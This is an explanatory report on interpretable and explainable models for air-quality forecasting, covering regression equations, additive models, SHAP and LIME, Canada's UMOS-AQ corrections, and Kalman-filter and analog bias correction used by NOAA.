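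Gondal, ul Qudous and Farhan (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, call simplicity, interpretability and auditability essential for city agencies. Prophet, an additive model, was the most accurate of the five models they compared on Beijing data. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Toronto's Vector Institute, advise developers to choose inherently interpretable models whenever performance allows. They argue that citizens expect clear reasons for government decisions that affect their lives, though they accept that low-stakes uses may not need them.

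Whether an air-quality forecast is high-stakes depends on what the agency does with it. A workable test is whether the forecast compels anyone to act. By that test, a builder in Delhi who must act on a forecast has a stronger claim to an explanation of it than someone who receives a British text alert. This test is more workable than Rudin and Carlson's standard, which is that in high-stakes decisions even one false alarm or miss could be too many, because every forecasting method regularly produces both.

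Supporters also differ on how much accuracy they would give up. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time and gives no explanations, and a doctor who is wrong 15 per cent of the time but can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool. An agency that applied that preference to smoke warnings would miss several times as many dangerous days so that it could explain its forecasts.

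Rudin's own proposals don't require this. The stricter one would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require an organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. An air-quality agency could easily meet the weaker rule, since a regression equation runs in a spreadsheet and the agency already has the readings to test it.

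### From straight lines to curves

The Salt Lake City equation is a linear regression. With p inputs x, each with its own coefficient b, and a constant b₀, the forecast f is:

f = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

An auditor can check which inputs the model uses, whether each coefficient has a sensible sign and whether the published forecast follows from the inputs. The weakness is that every effect must be linear. The Salt Lake City equation subtracts 0.541 for each extra unit of surface wind, whether the wind rises from 1 to 2 or from 9 to 10. In real air, a small increase in wind usually clears far more pollution when the air is calm than when it is already windy.

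A generalized additive model replaces each straight line with a curve g:

f = b₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ)

The curves need some restraint, or they will bend to fit every odd day in the record. A common method chooses the curves that minimise:

Σ (f − o)² + λ₁∫g₁″(x)²dx + … + λₚ∫gₚ″(x)²dx

The first part is the squared error against the observations o. Each other part grows as its curve bends more sharply. A large λ pushes its curve towards a straight line, and a small λ lets it follow the data closely. An auditor can plot each curve and ask, for example, why pollution seems to rise again at the highest wind speeds and how many days of data support that part of the curve.

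Suppose an additive model for PM2.5 has a base of 28 µg/m³. It adds 9 for winter and 14 for low wind, and subtracts 3 for the weekend:

28 + 9 + 14 − 3 = 48 µg/m³

The agency can tell the public that calm air is the largest reason for the high forecast. A forecaster who doubts the wind forecast can remove the calm-air term and get 34. The agency also needs to define the base, because the meaning of "plus 9 for winter" depends on it. If the base is a weekday outside winter with normal wind, the 9 is a comparison with the rest of the year. If the software measures each term from its average, as many programs do, the 9 is a comparison with the yearly average, which includes winter.

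Modellers often give up a simple sum of terms to improve the fit. AirNow's guidelines suggest forecasting the natural logarithm of the concentration, because pollution readings usually include many low values and a few very high ones. Terms that add on the logarithmic scale multiply on the ordinary one. A low-wind term of 0.3 multiplies the forecast by e⁰·³, or 1.35, which adds 14 to a forecast of 40 but 7 to a forecast of 20. The agency can still explain the effect of low wind, but as a 35% increase rather than a fixed amount.

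### Prophet, NeuralProphet and explainable boosting machines

Prophet, which Facebook released as free software, is an additive model built around time. For each time t, it calculates:

y(t) = trend(t) + seasonality(t) + outside inputs(t) + error(t)

The trend consists of straight segments that can change slope at certain dates. Seasonality is a repeating curve, which Prophet builds from waves:

seasonality(t) = Σ [aₙ cos(2πnt/P) + bₙ sin(2πnt/P)]

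P is the length of the cycle, such as a week or a year, and n counts the waves from one up to a chosen limit. The individual values of a and b are hard to interpret, but the curve they produce is easy to plot. Outside inputs, such as wind or temperature, each have their own coefficient. In the forecast of 48, the trend would contribute 28, the yearly curve 9, the weekly curve −3 and the wind 14.

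An auditor can see when Prophet's trend changed and check whether the date matches a real event, such as a power-station closure. The auditor also needs to check the inputs, because Prophet requires a value for each one at every future hour it forecasts. A weather forecast can supply the wind, but if an input is another pollutant, the agency has to forecast that pollutant first. Standard Prophet also has no term for recent pollution, so if smoke arrived last night and no outside input reflects it, today's forecast will be the same as if the air were clean.

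NeuralProphet adds the missing term. Gondal and colleagues give its equation, which in words is:

y(t) = trend + seasonality + events + past values + known future inputs + past inputs

In its simplest form, the past-values term is a weighted sum of recent readings. If the model gives a weight of 0.4 to yesterday's departure from normal, and yesterday was 30 µg/m³ above normal, the term adds 12 and the forecast rises from 48 to 60. An auditor can read each weight. But yesterday's high reading is a weak explanation of why the air will be bad tomorrow, even where it forecasts well. Users can also replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which makes that part of the model unreadable.

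Explainable boosting machines, which researchers at Microsoft developed, combine additive models with the boosted trees in software such as LightGBM. An ordinary boosted tree may ask about wind, then temperature, then the day of the week, so its effect can't be assigned to any one input. An explainable boosting machine limits most of its trees to a single input each and allows some to use a pair:

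f = b₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The trees that use only wind speed add up to one table, which lists how many micrograms the model adds or subtracts at each speed. Thousands of trees reduce in this way to one table per input and one grid per pair of inputs. These tables and grids are the model itself, so they can't be inconsistent with its forecasts. Auditors should look for sudden jumps in the tables, which often come from a few unusual days.

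### When a readable term misleads

Single terms can mislead even when the whole equation is correct. In the Salt Lake City equation, the day's maximum temperature has a coefficient of −0.31 per degree Fahrenheit, which lowers the PM2.5 forecast by 0.56 µg/m³ for each extra degree Celsius. But the stability term also contains the maximum temperature, and lowers the forecast by another 0.84 µg/m³. The full effect of one extra degree Celsius is therefore a drop of about 1.4 µg/m³, more than twice the effect of the temperature coefficient alone.

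Inputs that rise and fall together cause a similar problem that is harder to spot. On calm days, pollution often mixes through only a shallow layer of air. Suppose a modeller adds a term for shallow mixing to the example above. The software might assign 7 to low wind and 7 to shallow mixing, or 20 to low wind and −6 to shallow mixing. Both versions forecast 48 on a calm winter weekend with shallow mixing, and past data may not show which is better. The second implies that trapping pollution near the ground makes the air cleaner. On a rare calm winter weekend with deep mixing, the first forecasts 41 and the second 54.

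AirNow's guidelines recommend choosing inputs that differ from one another and note that one variable can often represent a whole group. Leaving out similar inputs makes the equation steadier, but the remaining term then covers their effects too. "Plus 14 for low wind" becomes "plus 14 for low wind and whatever usually comes with it". This matters when an agency plans restrictions, because a term for traffic may also reflect factories that operate on the same days. Banning cars could then cut pollution by much less than the term implies.

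Simple addition also assumes that each input has the same effect whatever the others are. The example model adds 14 for low wind in both July and January, although in January the calm air may also trap smoke from heating. The modeller can add another term, say 10 more when a winter day is calm, but eight inputs have 28 possible pairs and 56 possible groups of three. AirNow's guidelines suggest fitting a separate equation for each season or weather type instead. Each equation stays short but is fitted to fewer days of data.

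According to Rudin, a person can handle seven items at once, give or take two. AirNow's guidelines recommend five to ten inputs, though their reason is that too many make forecasts worse on new data. A forecast from a model with 200 terms can still be explained exactly, and an auditor with enough time can check every term. But if the five largest terms account for only half of a high forecast, the agency cannot give the public a short explanation.

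### Equations and additive models in US agencies

US agencies used readable models long before machine learning became common in air-quality forecasting. The Texas Natural Resource Conservation Commission forecast high ozone in Austin using a short list of conditions, reproduced in AirNow's guidelines. In July the forecast maximum had to be at least 92 °F and at least 20 °F above the morning low. The wind had to average under 5 knots during the day and under 7 in the afternoon, and the previous day's ozone had to have reached at least 70 ppb. Anyone could apply the list by hand, but it didn't predict an ozone concentration, and it ruled out a July day with a forecast maximum of 91 °F just as it did one of 70 °F.

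The guidelines describe regression as a common method that generally forecasts well. They give it the same accuracy rating as neural networks, which, according to the guidelines, took about 50% more effort for a slight improvement. That comparison dates from 2003 and covers only the small networks of the time. The guidelines also recommend that someone with meteorological experience check each result.

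States also use generalized additive models to study past days. Under US law, a state can ask the EPA to disregard readings that an exceptional event, such as a wildfire, pushed above the legal standard. To support a request, analysts can fit an additive model to ozone on days without smoke and then enter the weather from the smoky day. If the model predicts 62 ppb and the monitor recorded 78, the 16 ppb difference is evidence that smoke raised the ozone, provided the model rarely misses by that much on days without smoke. But smoke can dim the sun and cool the air, so the weather data may already reflect the fire.

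This work shows that regulators will consider evidence from additive models, but it doesn't show that the models forecast well, because the analysts knew what the weather had been and a forecaster has to rely on predicted weather.

### Canada's thousands of short equations

Canada uses regression in its daily public air-quality forecasts. Environment and Climate Change Canada, the federal environment ministry, runs a chemical transport model twice a day to forecast pollution up to 72 hours ahead. Moran, Savic-Jovcic and colleagues (2026) report in *Operational chemical weather forecasting* that the model's PM2.5 forecasts were too low on average in every month of 2021–22. A system called UMOS-AQ corrects the forecasts at each monitoring station using linear regression. The ministry then uses the corrected values of nitrogen dioxide, ozone and PM2.5 to calculate the Air Quality Health Index,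 the number it gives the public.

UMOS-AQ has a separate equation for each station, pollutant, season, forecast hour and daily run. Antonopoulos, Bourgouin and colleagues (2009), in *UMOS-AQ*, a presentation by the system's developers, list 84 possible inputs, including weather, the numerical model's pollution forecasts and the time of year. The developers set up the system so that each equation used only two to four of them on average. An equation of this kind, with invented numbers, might be:

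corrected PM2.5 = 4 + 0.6 × model's PM2.5 − 0.5 × wind speed

If the numerical model forecasts 30 µg/m³ and the wind speed is 4, the result is 4 + 18 − 2, or 20. Staff can see exactly how the system turned 30 into 20. To learn why the numerical model forecast 30, they would have to examine the winds, emissions and chemistry used in that forecast.

The whole system is much harder to read than one equation. In 2009 about 175 stations reported ozone, 160 PM2.5 and 120 nitrogen dioxide. With 48 forecast hours and two runs a day, that makes about 44,000 equations in use at a time. But the index for one place and hour depends on only three of them, which together use roughly six to twelve inputs. Rudin makes a similar point about some models built from logical rules, which can be large overall but have a short explanation for each case.

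The ministry recalculates the equations every week from the latest four months of forecasts and measurements. Regression makes this easy because the best coefficients depend only on running totals:

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀo

Here X is a table with one row per past forecast and one column per input, plus a column of ones for the constant, and o lists the matching observations. The products XᵀX and Xᵀo are sums over past days. The 2009 design stored these sums, updated them after each model run, and solved for new coefficients about once a week. Frequent updating lets the equations adjust when the numerical model changes or emissions shift suddenly, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the coefficients change, an auditor needs the equation from the week of the forecast.

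The system's developers acknowledged that regression tends to pull forecasts towards the average, which makes pollution episodes hard to predict. On the data used to fit a regression, the straight-line relation between forecast and observation is:

average forecast = mean + R² × (observation − mean)

If the mean concentration is 20 µg/m³ and R² is 0.6, the average forecast for days that reach 50 is 20 + 0.6 × 30, or 38. An agency with an alert level of 45 would miss many of those days. Four months of data also contain few high-pollution episodes to learn from. Neural networks that minimise squared error, such as AIFS-COMPO, also tend to under-forecast high-pollution days, so choosing a more complex model doesn't by itself solve the problem. AirNow's guidelines suggest a second equation for those days, and the Canadian developers thought forecasting categories instead of concentrations might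 work better.

Outsiders can check part of this system. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *AQHI data in CSV on MSC Datamart*, a guide to its public data files, lists separate labels for the numerical model's output and the version corrected by UMOS-AQ, so anyone can compare the two and see how large the correction was.

The ministry has also tried less readable methods. Teakles (2017) describes PROGNOS, a newer system whose prototypes included a random forest as well as linear regression. The prototypes forecast ozone, nitrogen dioxide and PM2.5 twice a day during the 2015 Pan American Games in Toronto. Environment and Climate Change Canada later announced that PROGNOS would replace the UMOS system for weather forecasts in October 2025, but Moran and colleagues still described UMOS-AQ as the source of the public index in May 2026.

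## The case for explaining a complex model after it is trained

If an agency finds that a random forest catches more exceedances than its regression equations do, Rudin would tell it to look harder for an interpretable model of equal accuracy. Supporters of post-hoc explanation would adopt the forest and use a separate method to explain each forecast. Residents would then get the better warnings, and officials could still give reasons for them.

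Supporters also argue that explanations reveal faults that test scores miss. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a program to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly, but their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but happened to appear mostly in the atheism messages. A pollution model could rely on a similar coincidence, and an agency that looked only at the model's error would probably adopt it. Ribeiro and colleagues add that explanations can expose data leakage, which occurs when a model is tested with information that would not exist when a real forecast is issued. The leaked input appears among the reasons for the model's prediction.

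The three methods below need only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers also use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for recognisable patterns inside a network.

### Permutation importance: shuffling one input

Permutation importance measures how much a whole model relies on an input, by scrambling that input and seeing how much worse the forecasts become. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a guide to a free machine-learning library, gives the calculation. If s is the model's score on a set of past days and sₖ is its score after the k-th of K shuffles:

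importance = s − (1/K) × Σ sₖ

Suppose a model has an R² of 0.70 on last year's data. An analyst shuffles the wind column three times, so that each day's forecast uses the wind from some other day, and gets R² values of 0.58, 0.62 and 0.60. The average is 0.60, so the importance of wind is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10.

An input's measured importance depends on both the score and the model used to calculate it. An input that matters little on ordinary days may matter a great deal on the few polluted ones, so an agency that issues warnings should repeat the calculation with its hit rate as the score. An input that a poor model barely uses may be very important to a good one, so scikit-learn advises checking a model's accuracy on held-back data before measuring importance.

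Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) note in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that an input one accurate model relies on may be unimportant to another. They therefore propose reporting the range of each input's importance across all the accurate models of a given type. If wind has an importance score of 0.10 in one model and 0.01 in an equally good one, an agency should not announce that wind is the main cause of the city's pollution.

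### LIME: a straight line near one forecast

Permutation importance can't explain why tomorrow's forecast is high. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains one forecast at a time. The name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the day's inputs.
2. Run the complex model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the real day.
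4. Fit a short linear equation to the results, using only a few inputs.

If f is the complex model, g the linear equation, z an altered copy and D its distance from the real day, LIME chooses the g that minimises:

Σ exp(−D²/σ²) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The user sets σ, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose a network forecasts 45 µg/m³ when the wind is 2 metres per second, 49 when it is 1.5 and 42 when it is 2.5. The best line through these points falls by 7 µg/m³ for each extra metre per second. The line is a useful description of a calm day, but at 9 metres per second it would give a negative concentration, so the explanation applies only near the conditions it came from.

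LIME is fast enough for a forecast office. Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, it explained one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest measuring how closely LIME's linear model matches the original model's predictions for the copies and showing users the result, so a forecaster could ignore an explanation that fits badly.

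### SHAP: dividing the forecast among the inputs

SHAP also explains a single forecast, but it starts from the average forecast and divides the difference among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for sharing a joint payoff fairly among players. The share φ of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

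Here n is the number of inputs, and S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's average forecast when only those inputs are known. The last bracket is the change in the average forecast from adding input i to S. The fraction in front makes the result an average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

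Suppose a model has two inputs, the last PM2.5 reading and the wind:

| What is known | Forecast (µg/m³) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the average forecast) | 20 |
| Last reading only | 35 |
| Wind only | 26 |
| Both | 45 |

With two inputs, each fraction is ½. The reading adds 15 if it comes first and 19 if it comes after the wind:

φ(reading) = ½ × (35 − 20) + ½ × (45 − 26) = 17

The wind adds 6 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second:

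φ(wind) = ½ × (26 − 20) + ½ × (45 − 35) = 8

The shares add up to 25, the gap between the forecast of 45 and the average of 20. On their own, the two inputs would add 15 and 6, a total of 21. The other 4 comes from the extra effect of calm air and an already high reading occurring together, and SHAP gives each input half of it.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that express a forecast as a sum of shares, only SHAP's rule meets three conditions: the shares add up to the forecast, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. Rudin objects that a second model built to explain the first will sometimes disagree with it. The first condition partly answers this objection, because exact SHAP shares always add up to the model's own forecast. The shares can still mislead,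 particularly when inputs rise and fall together.

Calculating each input's contribution to a forecast exactly requires covering every possible group of inputs, and 20 inputs form more than a million groups. Kernel SHAP estimates the contributions from a sample of groups and works with any model. Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP use shortcuts designed for tree ensembles and neural networks, respectively. In a linear regression with independent inputs, each contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the input's value and its average.

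Analysts can also average the sizes of the SHAP shares over many forecasts, ignoring plus and minus signs, to rank the inputs for the whole model. The same word, "wind", can therefore come with four quite different numbers:

| Method | What it describes | Invented result for wind |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Whole model | Shuffling wind lowers R² by 0.10 |
| LIME | One forecast | Near today's conditions, 1 m/s more wind lowers the forecast by 7 µg/m³ |
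| SHAP | One forecast | Today's wind puts the forecast 8 µg/m³ higher |
| Averaged SHAP | Whole model | Wind moves a typical forecast by 5 µg/m³ up or down |

### How widely researchers use these methods

SHAP is the most common method for explaining trained models in air-quality research. In the 2023 review by Houdou and colleagues, it appeared in 46.4 per cent of studies. Partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one or two inputs, appeared in 17.4 per cent. Two studies used permutation importance and one used LIME. Only 19 of the 56 studies reviewed predicted future pollution. Most of the others estimated concentrations at monitoring stations or mapped them between stations.

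*Explainable Deep Learning for Research on the Synergistic Mechanisms of Multiple Pollutants* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 95 articles on air and water pollution and found that explaining a tree ensemble with SHAP had become the dominant approach. It also gives SHAP's share in air-pollution forecasting as 46.4 per cent, but this is almost certainly the 2023 figure repeated, so it isn't evidence that use has held steady.

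Liu and colleagues criticize how researchers use the results. Most studies rank the inputs once for the whole dataset, although in the Chinese city of Zibo the contribution of ammonium to PM2.5 differed several-fold between clean and polluted periods. A ranking for the average day may therefore be wrong for the days when an agency has to issue a warning. Most studies also report each SHAP share as a single number with no margin of error.

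### A hybrid network in Qingdao

In *Forecasting Daily Ambient PM2.5 Concentrations in Qingdao City Using Deep Learning*, He, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to a network that forecasts the next day's PM2.5 in Qingdao, a Chinese port of about 10 million people. The network combines a convolutional part that picks out short patterns, an LSTM that follows them through time in both directions, and a transformer that compares every part of the sequence with the rest. Its inputs are the previous day's levels of five pollutants and 14 weather measurements.

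He and colleagues trained the network on data from January 2014 to August 2019 and tested it on data from 19 April to 31 December 2020. Its RMSE was 5.4 µg/m³ and its mean absolute error was 4.0, against 5.7 and 4.5 for a transformer alone. On the most polluted tenth of the test days, its mean absolute error was 8.6. They did not compare the network with a persistence forecast.

The reported accuracy may be too high. He and colleagues tried 27 settings for the transformer part, and the one they chose had an RMSE of 5.4. The other 26 had RMSEs between 7.5 and 9.5, all worse than the 6.3 of the weakest single network in the study. The figures for the chosen setting match the test results exactly, which suggests that they compared the settings on the test period. If so, part of the low error comes from choosing the setting that happened to do best on that period. SHAP can't reveal this problem,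 because it explains a network's forecasts whether or not they are accurate.

PM10 came first in the averaged SHAP ranking, followed by carbon monoxide, temperature, ozone, sulphur dioxide and humidity. PM10 includes all the particles that make up PM2.5, so the network probably used it in place of the previous day's PM2.5, which was not among the inputs. He and colleagues call the pollutants the main drivers of PM2.5 and recommend targeted emission cuts, but the ranking shows only what the network used. Carbon monoxide comes from burning fuel, as many fine particles do, so it can predict PM2.5 well even if cutting carbon monoxide alone would barely change PM2.5.

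The ranking is more useful as a reason to check the data. The correlation between PM10 and PM2.5 was 0.90, which looks high for readings taken a day apart. He and colleagues state that every input came from the previous day, but an agency should still confirm the dates, because same-day PM10 would reveal much of the PM2.5 level the model is meant to forecast.

### Using Shapley values to choose the inputs

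Shapley values can also improve a model before anyone uses it. *Development of a regional feature selection-based machine learning system* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes a research system that forecast PM2.5 up to 24 hours ahead at monitoring stations across China. The researchers began with 27 possible inputs, including monitor readings, weather, emissions and concentrations from the CAMS reanalysis. They used SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the model's accuracy instead of to a single forecast, so each input's share is the amount by which it reduces the error over the whole dataset.

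A SAGE calculation took one to two hours on average, too long to repeat for every station, so Fang and colleagues ran it at 15 randomly chosen stations in each of six regions. They did this for three types of model and four lead times, and kept the three highest-ranked inputs in each region. Recent PM2.5 ranked first everywhere. The north–south wind mattered on the North China Plain and in the Yangtze and Pearl river deltas, where it carries pollution between regions. In the Sichuan Basin, where high ground blocks the wind, moisture and rain mattered more.

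The test period ran from mid-October to the end of December 2019. On average across the three model types, using three inputs instead of all 27 cut the RMSE from 24.7 to 21.5 µg/m³ and raised R² from 0.6 to 0.7. Training time fell from 129 seconds to 18. The neural network improved most, with R² rising from 0.55 to 0.72. The random forest's R² rose only from 0.61 to 0.66, probably because a forest already gives little weight to many uninformative inputs. The system still tended to underestimate high concentrations, more so at longer lead times. An agency would also need a live substitute for the reanalysis, which reconstructs past conditions.

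This use of Shapley values is easier to defend than the Qingdao ranking because Fang and colleagues could check the choice of inputs against new observations. It also simplifies later explanations, since a forecaster can understand three contributions far more easily than 27.

### What a duty forecaster could do with an explanation

A forecaster who sees the example forecast of 45 could start with the largest share, the 17 from the last reading. If the monitor was faulty, the forecaster should correct the reading and run the model again. Subtracting 17 would give 28, but the model forecasts 26 without the reading, because the 17 includes only half of the extra effect of calm air and high pollution together. In a purely additive model, subtracting the term would give the right answer.

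If the model has a smoke input, its SHAP share shows how much an approaching plume has already added to the forecast, so the forecaster is less likely to count it twice. Staff could save the shares with each forecast and, after a bad miss, check whether the error began with the wind forecast or the pollution reading. They could also tell the public that particle levels are already high and the wind is too light to clear them.

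Liu and colleagues note that officials need to know whether cutting one emission will reduce a pollutant, and that SHAP shows only which inputs the model's forecasts depend on. It can't show, for example, whether stopping construction work in Delhi would clean the air.

### Trials with researchers and weather experts

No study discussed here tested explanations with the staff who issue an agency's air-quality forecasts. *AQX* is the closest in subject. In it, Velumani, Xia and colleagues built a display for a neural network that forecasts pollution across Hong Kong 12 hours ahead. SHAP would have been too slow because each input variable has 31,488 values, one for each of 2,624 map squares in each of the past 12 hours. They instead calculated how strongly a small change in each value would alter the forecast. They ignored the direction of the effect, so the display could show that the wind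 mattered but not whether it made the air better or worse.

Two researchers who had helped design the display then used it to examine ozone forecasts. One looked at a windy morning in May 2018 and found that the east wind had a large influence near the sea, as expected. The network was more accurate than the chemical transport model at the monitors, but the researcher trusted the transport model's map more, because ozone changes sharply over short distances and the network's map was too smooth. Two other researchers found the display useful in 50-minute interviews, though one struggled to remember one month's results while looking at another's. Nobody measured whether the display led to better forecasts.

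Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, asked what weather forecasters need from an explanation. Over a year they held sixteen online meetings with Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences, which had built a network that predicts rain up to six hours ahead. Outside experts then reviewed the explanations in three more meetings. The explanations showed that the network mostly used radar data from within about 150 kilometres. Rain moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so Kim and colleagues suspected that its predictions from the third hour onwards were guesses. Another explanation was misleading: it highlighted the edge of the radar's range, probably because the storm was arriving from beyond it.

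Kim and colleagues report that the explanations increased users' trust and helped them make decisions. Users preferred intuitive explanations to the output of explanation algorithms, even for examples that should have been easy to recognise. Forecasters wanted to know three things: how well the model does in each type of rain, why it made a forecast, and how confident they should be in it. Only the second calls for a method like SHAP. An agency can provide the other two by sorting its past forecasts by weather type and comparing each forecast probability with how often the event occurred.

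## The case for building atmospheric physics into the model

Some researchers propose building known physics into the model instead of explaining a complex model afterwards. Physics then produces part of each forecast, and less of it depends on patterns nobody can interpret. In *Interpretable Air Pollution Forecasting by Physics-Guided Spatiotemporal Decoupling*, Zhang, Ma and Schlesinger (2025) say that most air-pollution models trade performance against interpretability, and they designed a network for Stockholm to offer both.

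A model that starts with known facts, such as that smoke travels downwind, does not have to infer them from a few years of readings. Staff can also check the physical part of the model against a weather map. How much this helps depends on how much of the forecast that part produces.

Agencies mostly build in atmospheric physics by running a chemical transport model and correcting its output with a smaller statistical or machine-learning step, as Canada does with its regression equations. Zhang and colleagues instead put the physics inside the neural network.

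### Correcting tomorrow's forecast with yesterday's error

Numerical models tend to repeat their errors. The Kalman filter, an algorithm from 1960, keeps a running estimate of a model's error at each monitoring station and subtracts it from the next forecast. Delle Monache, Grell and colleagues (2006), in *A Kalman-filter bias correction of ozone deterministic, ensemble-averaged, and probabilistic forecasts*, give the calculation. If y is the latest error (forecast minus reading) and x is the estimated bias:

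new x = old x + β × (y − old x)

The gain β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest error. It depends on how uncertain the old estimate is (p), how much the true bias drifts from day to day (d), and how much a single day's error scatters at random (s):

β = (p + d) / (p + d + s)

new p = (p + d) × (1 − β)

If the bias drifts a lot and the scatter is small, a new error probably reflects a real change, so the gain is high. Delle Monache and colleagues tried ratios of d to s from 0.01 to 10 on ozone forecasts and chose 0.4. *Assessment of bias-adjusted PM2.5 air quality forecasts over the continental United States* (Kang, Mathur and Rao, 2010) used 0.06 for PM2.5. Repeating the two formulas until they stop changing gives a gain of 0.46 for the ozone ratio and 0.22 for the PM2.5 ratio.

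Suppose the filter estimates that a model forecasts 6 ppb too much ozone at 3 pm at one station. Today the model forecast 70 ppb for that hour and the monitor measured 54, an error of 16. With a gain of 0.46, the new estimate is 6 + 0.46 × (16 − 6), or 10.6. If the model forecasts 75 for tomorrow, the corrected forecast is about 64. An auditor can check the new estimate using yesterday's estimate, the latest error and the gain. The filter treats each hour of the day separately because a model's error at 3 pm may differ greatly from its error at 3 am.

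Smoke shows the weakness of the method. Suppose a numerical model has missed a fire and forecasts 12 µg/m³ of PM2.5 every day, while the filter, with a gain of 0.22, starts from an estimated bias of −1:

| Day | Numerical model | Corrected forecast | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, smoke arrives | 12 | 13 | 60 |
| 2 | 12 | 23 | 60 |
| 3 | 12 | 31 | 60 |
| 4, smoke has gone | 12 | 38 | 10 |

The filter's correction does almost nothing on the first day. Delle Monache and colleagues warn that the filter cannot predict a large bias when recent biases have been small. By the fourth day, the correction makes a nearly accurate forecast worse.

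The filter works well in ordinary weeks. Delle Monache and colleagues tested it on eight chemical transport models at about 360 stations in the north-eastern United States and southern Canada, over 56 days in the summer of 2004. It lowered the RMSE of seven of the eight models, and the average of the eight corrected forecasts was the best overall. It also improved estimates of the probability that ozone would exceed thresholds of 10 to 50 ppb, but it made them worse at 70 to 90 ppb, where public warnings begin.

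Kang and colleagues applied the filter to national PM2.5 forecasts for 2007 and found smaller errors at almost every one of about 500 stations. The numerical model's forecasts were too high in the eastern states in the cool months and too low in the warm ones, with the opposite pattern on the Pacific coast. The filter took two to three days to adjust when the pattern changed. It needs only two days of data to start at a new station. A station that loses two consecutive days of readings drops out until it has two good days again.

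### Correcting it with similar days from the archive

*Gridded Post-Processing Air Quality Predictions* (Alessandrini, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the analog method works with CMAQ, the chemistry model in NOAA's system. The method compares the new CMAQ forecast with past ones on pollution, wind, temperature and humidity, picks the closest matches, however old, and uses the readings from those days as the forecast.

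Suppose CMAQ forecasts 30 µg/m³ of PM2.5 for tomorrow with a wind of 2 metres per second. One past forecast had 28 µg/m³ and a wind of 2.5, and another had exactly 30 but a wind of 6. A simple way to compare them is to divide each difference by that input's usual spread, say 10 µg/m³ and 2 metres per second, then square and add:

First day: (2/10)² + (0.5/2)² = 0.10

Second day: (0/10)² + (4/2)² = 4

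The first day is a much better match. If the five closest days had readings of 38, 44, 35, 52 and 41, the corrected forecast is their average, 42. Three of the five readings were above 40, so the method also gives a 60 per cent chance of a reading above 40 tomorrow, without more runs of the numerical model.

This correction is unusually easy to explain, because an agency can list the five dates it is based on. But it depends on similar days in the archive, and a record-breaking fire has no close match there. *Enhancing Air Quality Forecasts Across the Contiguous United States (CONUS) During Wildfires* (2024) covers seven fire seasons, 2015 to 2021, at more than a thousand monitors. The uncorrected model's RMSE was 10 to 30 µg/m³ in the east and as high as 120 in the west. Analogs cut the RMSE by up to 25 per cent, and part of that gain came from adding a tracer for fire smoke and the previous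 day's highest reading to the search. In the first days of a fire, however, the corrected forecast was no better than the uncorrected one.

NOAA combines a Kalman filter with a search for similar days. NCEP's *Air Quality Prediction v6 (AQM) Update* (2021), a National Weather Service notice, lists a "Kalman Filter Analog" correction for PM2.5 among the July 2021 changes. The search runs on forecasts that the Kalman filter has already adjusted.

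Both methods need readings, and monitors are far apart. NOAA has corrected the forecast at the monitors and interpolated the corrections between them, so a plume that passes between two stations in clean air gets a correction suited to clean air. Alessandrini, Meech and colleagues (2026), in *Gridded post-processing of air quality predictions*, instead ran the analog search in every CMAQ grid cell. Since most cells have no monitor, they built two versions of substitute readings. One took the CAMS analysis, which arrives every 12 hours according to the 2024 account, filled in the hours between with the CAMS forecast, and adjusted the result towards AirNow readings. The other started from CMAQ's own analyses.

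In tests covering all of 2021, every version clearly beat the raw model. The CMAQ-based readings gave the best results overall, and the CAMS-based ones were best in extreme smoke. Daytime ozone forecasts improved, but night-time ozone remained difficult to forecast because of its chemistry and the shortage of observations. An auditor can still look up which past days the method chose for a remote cell, but the "readings" for those days are mostly model output.

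### NOAA's neural-network corrector

According to *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence for Improved Operational Air Quality Forecasting* (2021), the Kalman–analog method has long been successful, but extreme events, which are becoming more frequent, challenge it. NOAA and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, therefore began testing neural networks as the correction step.

Hamer, Sleeman and Stajner (2023), in *Forecast-Aware Model Driven LSTM*, used AirNow readings and NOAA forecasts from July to December 2019. Each NOAA run covered 48 hours and started from fresh weather data, so joining the runs end to end created artificial jumps. Their first LSTM learned these jumps, so they replaced it with three networks that each stay inside a single run. The first corrects the opening hours by reading later ones, the second corrects the middle, and the third corrects the end. The whole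 numerical forecast exists before the correction starts, so reading its later hours is not data leakage. A single national set of networks worked poorly, so they grouped stations by location, elevation and how urban they were, and trained a set for each group.

The corrected ozone forecasts had an RMSE 27 per cent below that of the raw forecasts. The test was easy because its ten days were scattered through the same months as the training data. Each run lasts 48 hours, so the run from the day before a test day also covers part of that test day. Unless the researchers also removed those runs from the training data, the networks trained on some of the readings used to test them.

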